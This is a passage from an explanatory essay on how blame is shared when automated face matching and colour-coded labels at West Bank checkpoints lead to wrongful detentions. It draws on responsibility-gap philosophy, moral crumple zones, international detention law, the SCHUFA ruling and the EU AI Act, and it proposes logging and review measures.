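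The shares of responsibility change if the flagged man himself comes to the gate. His face and card both match, so a stricter threshold makes no difference. The soldier can do everything right and still detain him without good reason. Only the agency, a commander with the power to insist on expiry dates, or the officer on the phone could have prevented this, and the officer only if the screen shows the date of the flag. The officer's share would be larger if the label were yellow, because the soldier would be waiting for instructions.

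### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. They may lose that ability if the machine changes its behaviour through experience. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

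Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied the problem to weapons. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, or it may have learned to behave in ways they couldn't foresee. The commander who sent it accepted a risk, as commanders do when they fire artillery shells that may land off target. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so using such a weapon would be wrong.

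Sparrow adds that letting a human make the final decision may not solve the problem. Fighter pilots may have to act within seconds on icons that mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the attack. A soldier looking at a red label is in a similar position, though with more time and less at stake.

A checkpoint involves much less of the unpredictability that creates the gap. The face matcher learned from data, but people entered the records and wrote the rule that turns a record into a colour, so an error in a record can produce the wrong colour even when the software behaves predictably. Nobody can foresee which traveller the software will wrongly match, but the army can measure how often false matches happen and set the threshold accordingly, as in Sparrow's artillery case. An army that accepts one false alarm per 1,000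 innocent travellers at a gate with 2,000 crossings a day has accepted about two false alarms a day.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) argues that the people who decide to deploy a weapon are almost always responsible for what follows. Their case is stronger for a checkpoint than for a weapon in flight, because a commander can watch a checkpoint for months, change its rules or switch the system off.

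But commanders can't correct errors that nobody reports to them. If soldiers record every arrest of a wanted man but no wrongful detentions, commanders will believe the system works well. Whether that belief excuses them depends on whether anyone tried to count the mistakes. In the West Bank, the Shin Bet also shares control of the records, and an army officer may have no authority to cancel one of its flags.

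DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, responds to the worry about opaque machines by arguing that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. A computer, however, can record what information it used. Such a record provides evidence for holding a commander responsible and does not absolve them. This is an advantage over a shouted order, but only if the army keeps the record and lets someone outside the chain of command read it.

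### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls this human operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but they were acting on wrong information. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had cut corners on testing valves.

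Another is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software controlled the car. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in current AI, for example when a nurse takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines.

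Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when the operator had some sign of trouble but lacked the information or authority to deal with it. At a checkpoint, this would fit an attack by someone whom a soldier had released despite a red label. The plasterer's five hours in custody are a different case, because they would probably never reach a newspaper. After a wrongful detention, the more likely danger is that nobody takes the blame.

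This difference gives soldiers more reason to protect themselves from blame by following a red label they doubt. The soldiers' published testimonies don't describe this motive, so it is an inference from how people are blamed in other settings.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. Patients' complaints of pain were the technicians' only warning, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A soldier acting on a cancelled order is in much the same position, with only the traveller's protest as a warning. A lengthy inquiry would probably blame the office that kept the record.

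How responsible operators feel is a separate matter, and it may affect how hard they look for errors. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but a computer let participants choose from all six, four, two or just one. Participants could also reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

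People who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who could select two or more. They did not hold the developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility went unassigned. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. People with one option also made better and faster decisions, because the computer had picked the right action in the earlier rounds.

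A soldier who must lock the turnstile on red resembles the group with one option. The patrol soldier who used Blue Wolf described being able to choose whether to detain, arrest, release or check someone, which should preserve more of the soldier's sense of responsibility. But if commanders punish every release, the extra options are what Faas and colleagues call pseudo-choices. It would then be unfair to blame the soldier for not releasing someone, even if the soldier felt guilty about it.

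### When human oversight protects the system

Governments often answer worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that take this approach, including 23 laws or bills. Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect, so the promise gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame for errors onto junior staff.

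Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false face match. The technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system, and the city disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation." By his own account, however, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible, because they chose to use software known to perform poorly on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

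Both could be right, because one person's blame does not reduce another's. The detectives could have checked more carefully, and the chief could have required them to. Detroit later limited warrants based on face matches, and that change in procedure protects future suspects better than disciplining one detective would.

The strongest reply to Green is that people do catch some errors, which can help a lot when most alerts are wrong. Soldiers who did as well as the reviewers Edakoth and colleagues tested would release most of the innocent people at the example gate, but also about a third of the wanted ones. This reply covers only false matches, so Green's criticism still holds for record errors.

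Green's claim that human oversight gives cover to a bad system fits Britain's coloured visa ratings better than it fits Blue Wolf. When inspectors criticised the visa ratings, the Home Office answered that officers assessed every application themselves. The Israeli army has not defended Blue Wolf in this way. It speaks of routine security operations, so human oversight seems to have played little part in making the app acceptable to the Israeli public.

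Green proposes "institutional oversight" in place of the promise of human oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned human checks work, and win public approval. The evidence requirement would suit a checkpoint well, because an army could test how its soldiers respond to deliberately false red labels before installing any cameras.

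Public approval is harder to apply because Palestinians in the West Bank can't vote for the Israeli government whose army scans them. Israeli voters could approve a system that makes them feel safer while others bear nearly all of its mistakes. A review that included the people scanned would need another way to represent them, such as an independent body they trusted enough to bring complaints to.

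### What detention law requires

International law makes the state answerable even if no individual deserves blame. Under Article 29 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, an occupying power is responsible for how its agents treat civilians in occupied territory, "irrespective of any individual responsibility". A state can't escape this by showing that its software was unpredictable, so the responsibility gap that philosophers describe concerns individual blame.

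The Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying power to take necessary measures of control and security, which can include checking identities, and to prosecute people for offences. Under Article 78, the occupying power can hold someone without charge only for "imperative reasons of security", and the person must have a right of appeal and regular reviews, if possible every six months. Israel disputes that the Convention formally applies to the West Bank but says it observes the humanitarian provisions.

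The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, bans arbitrary detention. Article 9 requires the authorities to tell people the reason for an arrest when they make it. Detainees can ask a court to rule on whether their detention is lawful, and victims of unlawful detention have a right to compensation. The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the Covenant, says a detention that follows national law can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate.

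A red label isn't legal grounds for a detention, though the order behind it may be. If a court has cancelled that order, it remains invalid even if the soldier acts on it in good faith. In a false match, the order is valid but names somebody else. Holding the traveller for a few minutes to read his card may still be reasonable, but continuing to hold him once the card shows he is someone else would not be. Labels also make it difficult to give reasons. A soldier whose screen shows only "arrest" can't tell the traveller why, and neither can a settlement guard looking at an unexplained White Wolf restriction.

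States must prosecute the unlawful confinement of a protected civilian, which is a grave breach of the Fourth Geneva Convention. It would be hard to prosecute a soldier who honestly believed a valid order existed, but easier to prosecute an official who knew the orders were false or out of date and let soldiers go on enforcing them.

Israel maintains that the Covenant doesn't apply to its conduct in the West Bank, because the treaty binds a state only within its own territory and because the law of armed conflict governs there. When Israel ratified the Covenant in 1991, it declared a state of emergency and suspended its obligations under Article 9 as far as the emergency required. The Human Rights Committee accepts that states may limit parts of Article 9 in an emergency, but says no emergency can justify an unreasonable or unnecessary detention.

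The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, rejected Israel's view of where the Covenant applies in an advisory opinion in 2004 and again on 19 July 2024. In the 2024 opinion, the court found by 11 votes to four that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. It also found that Israel's comprehensive restrictions on Palestinians there amounted to systemic discrimination. Advisory opinions are not binding, and Israel's government rejected the 2024 opinion.

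The opinion concerns the occupation as a whole, not a particular arrest, but its reasoning matters for labels because it applies even when the computer makes no mistake. A screen may correctly show that a man has no permit for a road that a settler could use without one. If the permit rule is itself discriminatory, correcting the records and improving the cameras would only enforce it more efficiently. The government and the commanders who made the rule are responsible for any such discrimination.

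### When a score is already the decision

An EU ruling about bank loans provides a useful test of whether a label or the person reading it makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

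Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it had made no such decision because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application, according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

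The court relied on what lenders did in practice. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The court also worried about a loophole in which the agency could say that it had not made the decision, while the bank, which had, might be unable to explain the score. The ruling moves responsibility towards the body that understands the calculation, the opposite of what happens in a moral crumple zone.

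Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it first. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must also provide safeguards.

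By this test, the label at a checkpoint would count as the decision if nearly every red label led to an arrest. The agency and the commander behind the label would then owe the traveller an explanation, and couldn't reply that the soldier had decided. Britain's red visa rating probably wouldn't count as the decision, since officers granted about half of the applications rated red. Most EU passenger alerts wouldn't either, because reviewers discard them. Applying the test to military checkpoints requires knowing how often soldiers override the label, and nobody has published that figure.

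The comparison is only an analogy, because the regulation doesn't bind the Israeli army in the West Bank and excludes national security and most police work. A separate EU directive for police data restricts solely automated decisions in similar words, but the court was not interpreting that directive.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency and can disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

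Awareness of the bias may not achieve much on its own, since the students whom Skitka trained to expect it still followed many wrong instructions. The supplier also controls only some of the causes. It can redesign a screen, but the organisation decides how long the queue is and whether an officer who has doubts gets into trouble.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. One wrongful detention can't prove automation bias, because obedience or an ordinary mistake would look the same. A court would need many decisions from the same gate, or an expert who could examine the screen, the workload and how long each decision took.

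For systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says one of them can be the person operating the system, and that automatic logging of the two checks can be enough.

The rule requires two people to agree, which avoids the weakness of the London trials, where one officer's view was often enough for a stop. It would protect travellers less if the second person had seen the first one's answer, and it does nothing about errors in the records.

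Exceptions remove much of this protection where it would be most relevant. EU or national law can set the two-person rule aside for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule also doesn't cover one-to-one checks of a face against a card. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could run a colour-coded checkpoint without following Article 14. The exclusion would not cover police use of the same system for ordinary law enforcement.

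The duties do not yet apply, even to civilian systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending EU regulation moved the date for biometric, policing and border systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### What a review would need

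To find out who was responsible for the plasterer's detention, an investigator would have to reconstruct what each person saw. The AI Act requires logs of remote biometric identification to record at least the time of use, the database searched, the picture that produced a match and the people who confirmed it. These records would help with a false match, but they would not show how close the match was, why the person was on the list or how old the entry was.

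| What to log | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Similarity score and threshold | Whether the match was a narrow one |
| Who paired the face with the identity number, and when | Whether the system opened the wrong person's record |
| Reason for the flag, who entered it and when someone last confirmed it | Whether the grounds were still valid |
| The screen as the soldier saw it | What the soldier could have noticed |
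| The soldier's action, with a short reason | Whether the soldier followed or overrode the label |
| Instructions given by phone | Whether somebody else made the decision |
| What investigators later found | Whether the label and the action were right |

The last row matters because no one can tell from an override rate alone whether soldiers released the right people. The two regions in the invented risk-rating example likewise had identical change rates but very different results.

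Soldiers should log a reason whether they follow a red result or override it, because requiring one only for overrides would make detention the easier choice. "I went by the screen" would be an acceptable and useful entry, since the reviewer would then know that nobody had checked the card.

Logging puts the people scanned at risk, because a complete record of every check also shows where Palestinians go and could feed back into the database that produces the labels. An army could reduce that risk by keeping the log separate from its intelligence files, giving access only to an independent reviewer, and soon deleting entries about people who passed without trouble.

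Security agencies will object that giving reasons could expose informants or warn a suspect, and in some cases they will be right. In those cases, a reviewer with security clearance can read the full reason and order a correction without revealing the source. Palestinians can already petition Israel's Supreme Court over security restrictions, and the judges can examine secret evidence. But a court case is a slow way to correct a clerk's mistake, and petitioners can't easily answer evidence they haven't seen.

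A simpler route would be to give anyone held at the gate for more than a few minutes a slip with the time, the place and a reference number. They could take it to an office independent of the agency that entered the flag, and that office would have to confirm or delete the entry by a fixed deadline. The slip needn't give the reason, but without the slip the plasterer wouldn't know that a computer had been involved, let alone that another man's number was attached to his face.

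The correction then has to reach every copy of the record, including those on soldiers' phones. Otherwise the next camera will flag the same person again, as happened in one of the London trials.
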